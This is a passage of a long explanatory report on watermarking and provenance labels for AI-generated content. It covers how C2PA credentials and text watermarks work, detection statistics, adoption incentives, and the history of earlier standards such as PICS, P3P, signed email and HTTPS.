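# What the history of provenance standards predicts for watermarking and labeling AI content

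## What provenance marks are and what counts as success

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what happened to it afterwards. A provenance mark is a machine-readable sign of that origin, which can indicate, for example, that an AI system generated an image or that a particular camera captured it. AI companies now attach such marks to text, pictures and other media. According to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, the European Union has required AI providers serving its market to mark generated content since 2 August 2026, and the accompanying code of practice has around 190 signatories.

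The idea behind provenance marks is much older than generative AI. Engineers have built schemes to authenticate the sender of an email and the number behind a phone call, label web pages by their content, trace copied music, record who took a photograph, and show that a website belongs to the organisation it names. Some of these schemes became nearly universal, while others were abandoned. We can use their history to judge the marks that AI companies are now adopting, provided we know how those marks work and what people expect of them.

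### Watermarks, credentials, labels and fingerprints

A watermark is a signal inside the content, made of slight changes to pixels, sound or word choice. People do not notice these changes, but a program called a detector can find them. The signal stays with the content wherever it goes, including when someone copies and pastes it. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, a Google technology, to watermark the images their models generate (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*).

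Content credentials are signed information that accompanies a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, publishes the format. Photo files have long carried unsigned metadata, such as the Exif fields in which cameras store their settings, but anyone can rewrite those fields. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), treats the cryptographic signature as the main advance over unsigned metadata, because tampering with signed metadata invalidates the signature.

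A label is a notice that a person can see, such as "AI-generated" beneath a post. Platforms often display a label when their software finds a credential or a watermark, but a label can also be based only on the uploader's declaration.

Fingerprinting is the alternative to marking. A program computes a compact summary of an image or recording and looks for a match in a database, without changing the content. Because these matches are approximate, C2PA (2025) recommends that a person review any credential retrieved this way. Young and colleagues consider fingerprinting too uncertain for high-confidence public results and expensive at scale, though useful to forensic investigators. The equivalent for text is a log of everything a model has written. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, object that this requires storing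 every user's exchanges with the model.

Software that guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text uses no mark, and its main attraction is that it needs no help from the AI company. Dathathri and colleagues point out that such classifiers perform poorly on kinds of text that were not in their training data and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. The differences between human and machine prose that these classifiers rely on may also shrink as models improve.

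### One photograph under C2PA

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions, which record the camera model, the location, a thumbnail, and the fact that the camera created the file. It also computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short string that would come out differently if anyone altered the data. C2PA calls this hash a hard binding because it ties the statements to one exact file.

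The camera next lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, commonly called a "content credential", which the camera embeds in the JPEG. If the camera is online, it can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed time-stamp. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that the time-stamp lets software confirm years later that the signature was made while the signer's certificate was valid.

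Back at the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture, which changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports C2PA checks the camera's manifest, records the result, and writes a new manifest with its own list of actions, hash and signature. The camera's manifest stays in the file as an "ingredient", the term for an earlier state or a component of the content. Under the current specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the newest manifest is the active one, and its hash must match the edited picture. The file no longer contains the original pixels, apart from any thumbnail, so the account of what the editor changed depends on the reliability of whoever signed the second manifest.

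When a reader opens the picture, a validator recomputes the hash, checks the signature and examines the signer's certificate. There are three possible grades of success:

- A *well-formed* manifest follows the rules of the format.
- A *valid* manifest also carries a correct signature, shows no change since signing, and comes from a signer whose certificate had not expired or been revoked.
- A *trusted* manifest is valid and has a certificate that leads back to an authority on an accepted trust list.

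The last grade matters most in practice. Anyone can create a key pair and sign a picture with it, and the signature will be valid. Only the trust list distinguishes a camera maker from a stranger using its name. C2PA opened its official list through a public conformance programme, and the interim list that early validators relied on received its last additions before 1 January 2026.

All of this machinery predates C2PA, which deliberately preferred existing standards. Its certificates are the same X.509 type that browsers use to check secure websites, although C2PA maintains a separate list of authorities. The history of web certificates is therefore directly relevant to content credentials, because it shows how the same technology fared under different incentives.

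An AI-generated image goes through the same steps with different assertions. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, Fritz (2026) describes a generator that attaches the model's name and a statement that AI made the image, then signs both. Anthropic attaches this kind of credential when Claude produces a PNG, JPEG or SVG file.

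If the newspaper's editor had used software without C2PA support, the camera's manifest would have been lost or failed validation. C2PA addresses this by storing a copy of the manifest in a repository and hiding an identifier in the picture as a watermark. A validator that finds the watermark can use it to retrieve the manifest. If it finds no watermark, it can search by the picture's fingerprint instead. Young and colleagues regard combining signed manifests with watermarks as the most promising way to get results the public can rely on.

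A picture with a trusted manifest can still mislead. The photographer might have staged the flood or written a false caption before signing. C2PA states that its credentials do not indicate whether the recorded information is true. Fritz lists this among the system's limitations, because someone can sign a false statement as securely as a true one.

The checks have also had gaps. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) formally analyzed version 2.2 of the C2PA specification and tools that conform to it. They found that conforming validators accepted manifests signed with certificates known to be compromised, that different validators gave inconsistent results, and that the format let people alter certain excluded parts of a file without detection. C2PA adopted some of their proposed repairs in version 2.3.

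### How a text watermark works

Text copied out of a chat window loses any file metadata, so it needs a different method, one that uses the way language models generate text. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" with little difference to the reader.

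Watermarking software replaces the random number with one that only looks random, which it computes from a secret key and the last few words. Anyone with the key and the text can compute the same number again. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knows pi could later tell from a list of the moves that they came from pi.

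Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed this approach in 2022 while working at OpenAI. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he stresses that the quality of the text does not suffer, because the scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the software uses them. People found this counterintuitive. For each candidate word, the key and the preceding words produce a number r between 0 and 1. The software picks the candidate with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability.

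Suppose "overcast" has probability p = 0.6 and "grey" has p = 0.4, and the key yields r = 0.5 for "overcast" and r = 0.7 for "grey". Then r^(1/p) is about 0.31 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", so the software writes "grey". In another sentence the key yields different numbers, and "overcast" may be chosen. Over many contexts, each word is chosen at a rate equal to its probability. This is because −ln(r)/p behaves like a random waiting time with rate p, and the largest r^(1/p) corresponds to the shortest wait. Each candidate's chance of having the shortest wait is proportional to its rate. The chosen words nevertheless have higher r values than chance would produce, and a detector with the key can measure that excess.

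Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described by Dathathri and colleagues, replaces this rule with a tournament. The software computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens, then uses the seed to derive several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. For a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score under the first function advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The second function decides the second round and the third decides the final, whose winner becomes the next token in the text.

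Matches between two candidates preserve the model's probabilities on average, because both candidates come from the same distribution and, across many seeds, each is equally likely to have the higher score. Larger matches change the probabilities. If two of three candidates are "overcast" and the third is "grey", a random draw would pick "overcast" eight times in twelve, but the scoring rule picks it only seven times in twelve. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for operators who want a stronger watermark and accept some loss of quality.

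For detection, the software recomputes the seed at every position in the text, looks up the scores of the tokens that actually appear there, and takes the average. With *m* scoring functions and *T* tokens, the formula is

Score = (1 / *mT*) × the sum of all *m* × *T* individual scores.

Text without the watermark scores about one half on average, and watermarked text scores higher. The operator sets a threshold above which the detector reports a match. The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't use the language model, but it requires the key, and each company has its own.

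To test whether watermarking affects quality, Google DeepMind watermarked part of the live traffic of its Gemini chatbot and compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million responses. It found no significant difference, which is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably affect quality in ordinary use. The method does make repeated answers to the same question vary somewhat less, a small drawback that users rating a single answer would not see. Anthropic uses a version of the same technique for Claude.

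### How much text a detector needs

In a simplified example of watermark detection, each word either fits the key or does not. On average, half the words in unmarked text fit, and the watermark raises that share to 60%.

In 200 words, chance alone would give 100 fits on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The watermarked text has 120 fits, which is about 2.8 standard deviations above chance. In 400 words, chance would give 200 fits on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the watermarked text has 240, which is 4 standard deviations above chance. The score grows with the square root of the length, so a passage must be four times as long to score twice as high.

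A detector's false positive rate, the share of unmarked items it wrongly reports as marked, depends on which of these scores is used as the threshold. By the normal approximation, unmarked text reaches 2.8 standard deviations about once in 400 cases and 4 standard deviations about once in 30,000. A university that ran 10,000 human-written essays through a detector with the lower threshold would accuse about 25 innocent students. With the higher threshold it would probably accuse none, but it would also miss many short pieces of marked text.

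Detection depends on the model's freedom to choose words as well as on the text's length, because the watermark can act only where the model has a real choice. Anthropic notes that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the one correct continuation is "Mathematica", and after "2 + 2 =" it is "4". Code offers few free choices outside its comments, since a different term may stop the program from running. If half the words in the 400-word example are fixed in this way and fit the key only by chance, the overall share of words that fit falls from 60% to 55% and the score drops from 4 to 2. The text would need 1,600 words to reach 4 again, because halving the share of free choices quadruples the length required.

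SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each word than this simple scheme. In most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds, so each token contributes 30 scores, though later rounds add less because earlier ones have used up some of the available randomness. They observe that larger models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. Better models may therefore leave less room for a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that several older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the parameters that control random choice.

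A positive result indicates only that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas and their order are the person's own. If Claude only corrects the spelling, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. A negative result indicates even less, since a person or another company's model may have written the text, or the text may be too short or too factual to test. Whether the watermark remains after someone rewrites the text is a separate question.

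### Four goals that people confuse

Young and colleagues list general confusion about the purpose and limits of these methods first among their findings. Much of the argument over whether marking "works" arises because people have different purposes in mind. There are at least four such purposes, and a scheme can serve one well but fail at another.

The most modest goal for a provenance mark is to identify the output of cooperating AI companies. A provider may want to recognise its own model's text, or a platform may want to sort the images that people upload. Most users have no reason to remove the mark, so it has to survive ordinary handling but hardly needs to resist a determined opponent. Success is naturally measured by coverage, the share of all AI-generated content that still carries a detectable mark when someone checks it, together with the false positive rate.

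The situation reverses when the goal is to prove that a real photograph is real, because the photographer or news agency wants people to believe the picture and will take trouble to keep the proof attached. Marks on AI content do little for them, since a picture without an AI mark isn't necessarily genuine. They need a camera that signs each picture as it is taken and protects its signing key. Young and colleagues argue that an ordinary offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and that the device needs a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware. Success here means that genuine pictures have valid credentials when somebody disputes them, even if most pictures have none. Young and colleagues also worry about what happens to authentic pictures without credentials if the public learns to distrust them.

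Catching deceivers is a far harder task, since the deceiver chooses the tool and handles the file. A scheme can mark most AI content and still miss most of the deceptive content. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI images come from companies that mark their output, and every mark survives. Coverage is 90%. If 20 of the images are fraudulent and 15 of those were made with tools that don't add marks, the marks expose only 5 of the 20. The relevant measure is therefore the share of deceptive content that a scheme catches, not the share of all AI content that it marks. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, another study for the European Commission, adds that marks that survive heavy editing are open to forgery, while marks that resist forgery are easy to remove.

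Finally, informing readers depends on what they understand when they see a label. An accurate watermark can lead to a misleading label. The translated essay from the previous section carries a genuine watermark, but a reader who sees "AI-generated" above it will probably conclude that no person wrote it. Labeling succeeds if it gives readers more accurate beliefs about both labeled and unlabeled content.

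These purposes also conflict. A public detector would help readers and journalists, but an attacker could use it to keep altering content until the watermark was no longer detected. Young and colleagues therefore advise additional safeguards before a company makes its detector public. Anyone who says a marking scheme has succeeded or failed needs to specify which purpose they are judging it by.

### From the generator to the reader

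Whatever the goal, a mark has to pass through several parties before it has an effect. Fritz's study follows one AI-generated image through these steps: the provider signs the image, a user downloads it and posts it on a social network, the network's software checks the signature against a list of known providers, and the network labels the image as AI-generated.

Someone must first *apply* the mark, which depends on the company that runs the generator or makes the camera. The mark must then *survive* every edit, upload, conversion and screenshot until somebody checks it. Many platforms strip metadata from uploaded files to save space or protect privacy, so even a valid credential can be lost before any reader sees the picture. Next, software must *read* the mark. A watermark needs the right detector and key, a credential needs a validator with an up-to-date trust list, and neither mark is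 useful on a platform that doesn't check for it.

The result must also be *shown* to a person who can use it. Members of the public need a visible label, while a moderator or fact-checker may see a line in an internal tool. Lastly, somebody must have *acted on* it, because a mark that passes every earlier stage without changing anyone's conduct achieves only compliance. A reader might withhold belief, an editor might decline to publish, or a platform might limit distribution.

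Each condition depends on the ones before it, and different parties control them. An AI company can guarantee that its images leave its servers with a mark, but it cannot make a social network keep that mark or a reader care about it. Control was divided in the same way in older provenance schemes. The following sections examine how earlier schemes met each condition and how AI marks are meeting it now.

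## Who gains from adopting a mark before others do

An AI company that marks its output bears the burden immediately. Much of the benefit goes to strangers who read the output later, and only if they have software that checks for the mark. Earlier provenance schemes had the same problem, and several never overcame it. Economists had explained the problem in the 1980s, while studying products that become more useful as more people use them.

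### Critical mass

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, showed that when a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, its success can depend on what buyers expect. If people expect few others to buy it, they stay away and the expectation comes true. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry would not remain stuck with an old standard if every firm preferred a new one and knew that the others did too. If each firm was unsure whether the others would follow, however, all of them might wait, a problem Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

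A simple model shows where a scheme gets stuck. Suppose that joining is worth a + bn to a participant, where n is the share of possible participants who have already joined. A lone adopter gets a, and b is the extra value of joining when everyone else has joined. If joining costs c, it pays when a + bn is greater than c, which means that n must exceed

(c − a) / b.

This threshold, the critical mass, is 30% when a = 1, b = 10 and c = 4. At 20% adoption, joining is worth 3 and costs 4, so nobody new joins. At 40%, joining is worth 5, so adoption grows without outside help. Full adoption would leave every participant 7 better off, but a scheme that starts with no participants won't attract any on its own.

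A subsidy that lowers c from 4 to 3 reduces the critical mass from 30% to 20%. Bundling the mark with something adopters want for its own sake could instead raise a from 1 to 3, which reduces the critical mass to 10%. If a reaches 4, the first adopter breaks even and no critical mass is needed. Advocates who describe how useful a scheme will be once everyone has joined are describing b. Doubling b to 20 halves the critical mass to 15%, but raising b alone never makes it worthwhile to go first.

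Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, use a more general version in which each user has a different cost and a benefit that depends on who else has joined. Adoption can then proceed without coordination only if there is some order in which each newcomer gains by joining those who have already adopted. A scheme may therefore spread through a group with unusually high benefits and go no further. They give the example of IPsec, a standard for securing any internet traffic. Organisations used it to connect their own staff to their own networks, which didn't benefit anyone outside, so this use did little to spread it. Fax machines did spread beyond such a group. Companies bought them to link their own offices, and those machines then made a fax worth having for others.

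### The cost of rejecting unmarked messages

Ozment and Schechter use two email users to explain another difficulty with schemes that prove origin. Bob, who checks signatures, receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may well be genuine if she never does, and Bob cannot tell which unless he already knows her practice. If he accepts unsigned mail, a forger can simply leave off the signature, but if he rejects it, he loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted the scheme.

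We can add this loss to the model as d(1 − n), since it shrinks as more people join. Joining and rejecting unsigned mail is now worthwhile only when n exceeds (c + d − a) / (b + d). With the earlier numbers and d = 6, the critical mass rises from 30% to about 56%.

Bob could accept unsigned mail with a warning, but most of the warnings would be false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 unsigned messages are forged, 9,990 of the warnings are false, and he will soon ignore them all. Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, cites uncertain incentives and this neglect of base rates as reasons why optional security protocols have been hard to deploy.

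Secure Shell (SSH), a tool for controlling a remote computer, avoided both problems. Ozment and Schechter say it succeeded partly because it was easy to switch to, since its commands worked much like the ones they replaced. Administrators already feared password theft and could require SSH within their own organisations. The software also remembered which servers had authenticated themselves before, and people mostly connected to the same few servers. In the model's terms, a was high, c was low and d was close to zero.

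Thaler and Aboba (2008) reached similar conclusions from case studies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board. The two most important factors in a protocol's early success were meeting a real need at an acceptable cost and benefiting early adopters even when the rest of the internet did not support it. It also helped if the people who did the work were the ones who gained. Multicast, which sends one stream to many receivers across networks, did not meet this last condition because every router on the path had to support it while applications got most of the benefit.

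Technical quality had little effect on adoption at first. WEP, the original security standard for wireless networks, had serious flaws but spread widely because each network owner could turn it on alone and there was no alternative. Thaler and Aboba chose their cases to illustrate their conclusions, so we cannot use their study to estimate how often a protocol with these advantages fails. They also advise waiting five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure. By that standard, it is too early to judge text watermarks, but we can judge the voluntary schemes of the 1990s and early 2000s.

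### Labels for web pages

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, developed the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS) in 1995 and 1996, when the US Congress was legislating against indecent material online. PICS was a format for labels that filtering software could read. The best-known labels came from the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC), a non-profit that began by rating computer games. A site owner answered a questionnaire about sex, nudity, violence and language, received a score from 0 to 4 for each, and pasted the label into the site's code. Microsoft built a filter for these labels into Internet Explorer in 1996.

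PICS had a published format and a major browser that could read it, but most site owners had no reason to take part. They had to rate their pages, while the benefit went to parents who had turned on the filter. If those parents blocked unrated sites, they lost most of the web, and if they allowed them, the filter missed most of what it was meant to block. Some publishers could also lose readers by labeling, because an honest violence score could get a war report blocked while a rival's unlabeled report got through. American news organisations declined to rate their news in 1997.

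Site owners had one reason of their own to join, because rating themselves might persuade Congress not to regulate them. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions, which probably weakened that reason. The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA) took over RSAC's system in 1999 and gave it an international vocabulary, but the new questionnaire did not change who did the work and who benefited. The W3C replaced PICS with another labeling format in 2009, and the Family Online Safety Institute, which had absorbed ICRA, discontinued the labels in 2010.

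### Privacy declarations

The W3C's Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), finished in 2002, let a website describe its privacy practices in code that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. Here too the website did the work and the visitor benefited, but Microsoft gave some sites a reason of their own to adopt it. By default, Internet Explorer 6 blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, unless they sent a "compact policy", a string of short codes summarising what they did with data.

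In the model, Microsoft had raised a, but the reward was for sending acceptable codes, and the browser could not check them against what the company did. In *Token Attempt*, Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to look for invalid, missing and contradictory codes. They found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%, including 21 of the 100 most visited. Thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that web developers had recommended to one another to avoid cookie blocking. Under Internet Explorer's default settings, 98% of the invalid policies left the cookies unblocked.

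The 34% includes typing mistakes as well as deliberate evasion, so it overstates dishonesty in that respect. But it also misses some dishonesty, because the software could not detect a false policy with correct syntax. Google wrote in its header that the header was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted it. The W3C stopped developing P3P in 2006 for lack of support from browser makers, Microsoft dropped it in Windows 10, and the W3C declared it obsolete in 2018.

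Few site owners had a reason to adopt PICS, but thousands adopted P3P for a reason that had nothing to do with accuracy. A social network that promoted any photograph with a content credential, without checking who had signed it, would create the same incentive.

### Signed email

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting and signing messages. S/MIME, a rival standard that uses certificates, followed in the mid-1990s, and Microsoft and other companies built it into their mail programs. A signature lets the recipient confirm who sent a message, but the sender has to obtain a key or certificate, protect it and move it to every new device. The recipient also needs compatible software and a reason to check the signature.

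Signing and encrypting email took senders considerable effort. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar (1999) gave 12 people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted messages with PGP 5.0, and only a third succeeded. The sample was small and the software has since improved, but adoption stayed low for decades. In *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, Christian Stransky, Oliver Wiese and colleagues (2022) examined the email of 37,089 users at a large university from 1994 to 2021. Only 5.46% had ever used PGP or S/MIME. Of nearly 82 million messages, 2.8% were signed and 0.06% were encrypted.

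One university cannot represent all email, but the study also tests the model. Some pairs of S/MIME users had already exchanged certificates, so the other party's adoption was no longer an obstacle. On average, they still encrypted only 3.36% of the messages they sent each other. Network effects therefore cannot fully explain the low use of encryption. The effort of using the software, or a lack of interest in what it offered, was enough to keep even people who had adopted S/MIME from encrypting most of their messages.

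S/MIME survives mainly inside governments and companies that issue the certificates and require their use, much as IPsec survives inside corporate networks. Mail providers later began authenticating sending domains on their users' behalf, and this spread much more widely because individual senders didn't have to do anything.

### What an AI company gains and loses

A text watermark adds almost nothing to an AI company's cost of running its model. The larger cost is the loss of customers who may leave for a rival that doesn't mark. That loss shrinks as more rivals adopt marks, so it has the same form as Bob's, d(1 − n). The company also gains little from its rivals' marks, so b is close to zero. With a = 1 and c = 4, marking would then be unprofitable even if every rival did it. It would become profitable only with a large enough benefit from outside the network or penalty for not marking.

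OpenAI's early history fits this account. Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum (2024) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had held back a finished text watermark for about a year. According to internal documents, its detection rate was 99.9% when there was enough text. In a survey OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favoured a detection tool by four to one. But in a separate survey in April 2023, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival did not. OpenAI gave other reasons for holding back, including the risk of stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language. We cannot tell from the reporting how much weight each reason had.

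Marking its output can arguably benefit a company even when no law requires it. A company that trains models on text from the web may want to exclude what its own models generated, because repeated training on generated text can degrade a model. A private detector would be enough for this, so the company would benefit even if no one else adopted marking. But its key detects only its own output, so the benefit is limited, and companies with a large share of the market gain the most.

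A watermark may also reveal that a rival has trained on a company's output without permission. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned models on watermarked text and looked for traces of the watermark in the models' output. With access to a fine-tuned model's weights, they could detect the training with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. This gives companies a commercial reason to mark their output, although a rival who knows about the method can paraphrase the text before training on it.

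Yepeng Liu, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues judge in *LLM Watermarking Should Align Stakeholders' Incentives for Practical Adoption* (2025) that the gains from early adoption have been too small to bring watermarking into general use. They blame slow deployment on conflicting incentives among AI companies, platforms and users, and list competitive risk among the barriers. They think a text watermark offers its provider only a modest benefit as a tool against misuse, and has better prospects in narrow uses such as cleaning training data.

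Google is the main exception among AI providers, most of which waited for the law before marking their text. It has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, two years before the European duty applied. Google may have expected the law, and because it runs a search engine, it has more use than most companies for recognising its own output. Its decision shows that at least one large provider can find it acceptable to mark text when its competitors do not.

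### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Anthropic's announcement of a watermark in August 2026 tested how many customers would leave. By 14 August, dozens of people had written on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions because of it. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four of them, who used Claude for coding, business documents, research, editing and translation. Some feared trouble with clients, employers or institutions that restrict AI-generated work.

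Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, cancelled a Claude plan that starts at $100 a month. He worried that his own writing would carry the mark even if Claude had only translated it, checked its spelling or corrected its citations. He told Business Insider that he was moving to other products, including xAI's Grok, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raised the same concern about press releases that people draft and Claude tidies up.

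These users were right about translation, though they had less reason to worry about spelling corrections. But they objected mostly to what other people would conclude from the mark. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that a watermark reduces many kinds of AI use to a yes or no, and that people hostile to AI will use the watermark to accuse those who use AI responsibly. He argues that the harm falls mainly on legitimate users.

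Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, defends Anthropic. She says small businesses and fiction writers were prominent among the critics, but she regards the conclusions readers draw from a mark as a problem of social norms, and says Anthropic had been open about what a mark means. The AI Act neither requires nor forbids marks on standard editing, and she thinks it reasonable not to separate edited from generated text at this scale. She advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy to avoid using Claude, even for part of the work. This is sensible advice for writers, but a company loses customers when they follow it, which discourages companies from marking first.

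Anthropic seems to have lost few customers. It told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations since the announcement, but this was the company's own statement, made within days, when many subscribers had already paid for the month. Its later conduct is better evidence. By December 2026 it had extended the watermark to older models, including Claude Opus 3, and still applied it worldwide. European law required the extension for Europe, but a company losing many customers elsewhere would have had good reason to limit the watermark to Europe. Edwards finds it strange that Google's similar step had caused no comparable reaction. By December, dissatisfied users had fewer alternatives, since several of Anthropic's main competitors had signed the same code of practice.

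### Two ways to limit the cost

Anthropic said it rolled out the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka questioned this, because software adds the watermark while the model is writing and could in principle do so only for European users. A reader replied that the AI Act covers companies that offer their models in the EU, and that people there may use text generated elsewhere. Masnick also doubted Anthropic's explanation, since websites routinely restrict features by country. Anthropic does face a difficulty that an ordinary website doesn't, because it applies the watermark at the level of the model and also supplies its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose business customers may serve people anywhere.

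OpenAI chose differently seven weeks later. On 5 October 2026 it announced that it would watermark text only in the EU, for eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Reece (2026), a blogger who hoped the watermarking would not spread further, quotes OpenAI as saying it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and says that views about its benefits are still developing.

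On this model, OpenAI may have a commercial reason for the regional limit. Inside the EU, its competitors have the same legal duty, so a customer who dislikes watermarks gains little by switching. Elsewhere, an unmarked ChatGPT can attract people who leave Claude because its output is marked. OpenAI avoided the risk of losing customers this way, which Anthropic accepted. OpenAI says a regional launch gives it room to learn, and it could have both motives.

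OpenAI offers the watermark in every country to developers who build products on its models, but leaves it off by default. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company wants these customers to decide how watermarking fits their own transparency obligations. OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source, which would lower the cost for other companies. Thaler and Aboba found that open-source releases helped earlier protocols.

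When the watermark is optional, thousands of separate businesses decide whether to adopt it, rather than OpenAI. A company that has to show a European regulator that its text is marked benefits immediately from turning the watermark on. A company that sells a writing assistant in the United States would face the same customer complaints for little benefit, so it probably won't turn the watermark on, just as most website owners didn't add PICS labels.

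## When a few companies can make a mark universal

Website owners mostly ignored PICS labels in the 1990s, but two decades later they adopted another mark, HTTPS, almost universally. HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and the site presents a certificate to prove that it controls its domain name. In 2015, 30–45% of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 95–99% by around 2020.

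HTTPS became common mainly because of a few organisations that controlled browsers, hosting services and the supply of certificates. Other marks spread in a similar way, and their history helps identify which companies could make AI marks equally common.

### Secure websites

Until 2015, the owner of a small website usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a service of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), made certificates free and automated the process. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of its five initial sponsors. IdenTrust, an established certificate company, vouched for the new service so that existing browsers would accept its certificates.

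Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate in September 2015, its millionth in March 2016 and its hundred-millionth in June 2017 (ISRG, 2025). It now covers more than 700 million websites, according to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025). Many of the sites' owners have never dealt with it directly, because companies such as Squarespace and Shopify, which host sites for small businesses, built it into their own systems.

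*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that the share of sites using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in a year among 100 popular sites outside Google, and from 5% to 10% in ten months among roughly a million sites. The paper credits Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms for the growth among smaller sites, and public demand and new browser features that required HTTPS for the growth among large ones. These explanations are the judgments of engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, which were all promoting HTTPS, and the data cannot separate one cause from another.

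Google had also begun to favour HTTPS sites in its search results in 2014, though it called this "a very lightweight signal". Warnings came later and grew stronger as adoption rose. The digital rights group EFF (2017) reported that HTTPS protected about half of internet traffic in February 2017 and 66% of page loads by the end of that year.

| Date | HTTPS share around that time | What Chrome did when a page lacked HTTPS |
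|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% of page loads | Gave no explicit warning |
| Early 2017 | About half of traffic | Warned on pages that requested passwords or card numbers |
| July 2018 | More than 66% of page loads | Showed "Not secure" on every such page |
| October 2026 | 97% or more of page loads on public sites | Required the user's permission before connecting |

All the figures show that HTTPS had reached a majority of page loads before Chrome put a warning on every page without it. The figures come from different browsers, however, and are not exactly comparable. In Firefox, for example, the worldwide HTTPS share has stayed near 80% since about 2020. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that while unencrypted pages were common, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without disrupting people's browsing.

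Browser makers also decide which certificates to trust. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use ECDSA P-256 cryptographic keys. Site owners have until 15 March 2027 to replace the affected certificates, or Chrome will show their visitors a full-page warning.

### Authenticated email

Email authentication, which has three parts, spread much more slowly, although mail providers could have required it years earlier.

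- *SPF* (Sender Policy Framework) is a public list of the servers that may send the bank's mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- *DKIM* (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a signature that the bank's mail server adds to the message. The receiving server checks it with a public key from the bank's domain records.
- *DMARC* (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address that the reader sees. Without it, a fraudster could pass SPF and DKIM with his own domain while displaying the bank's address.

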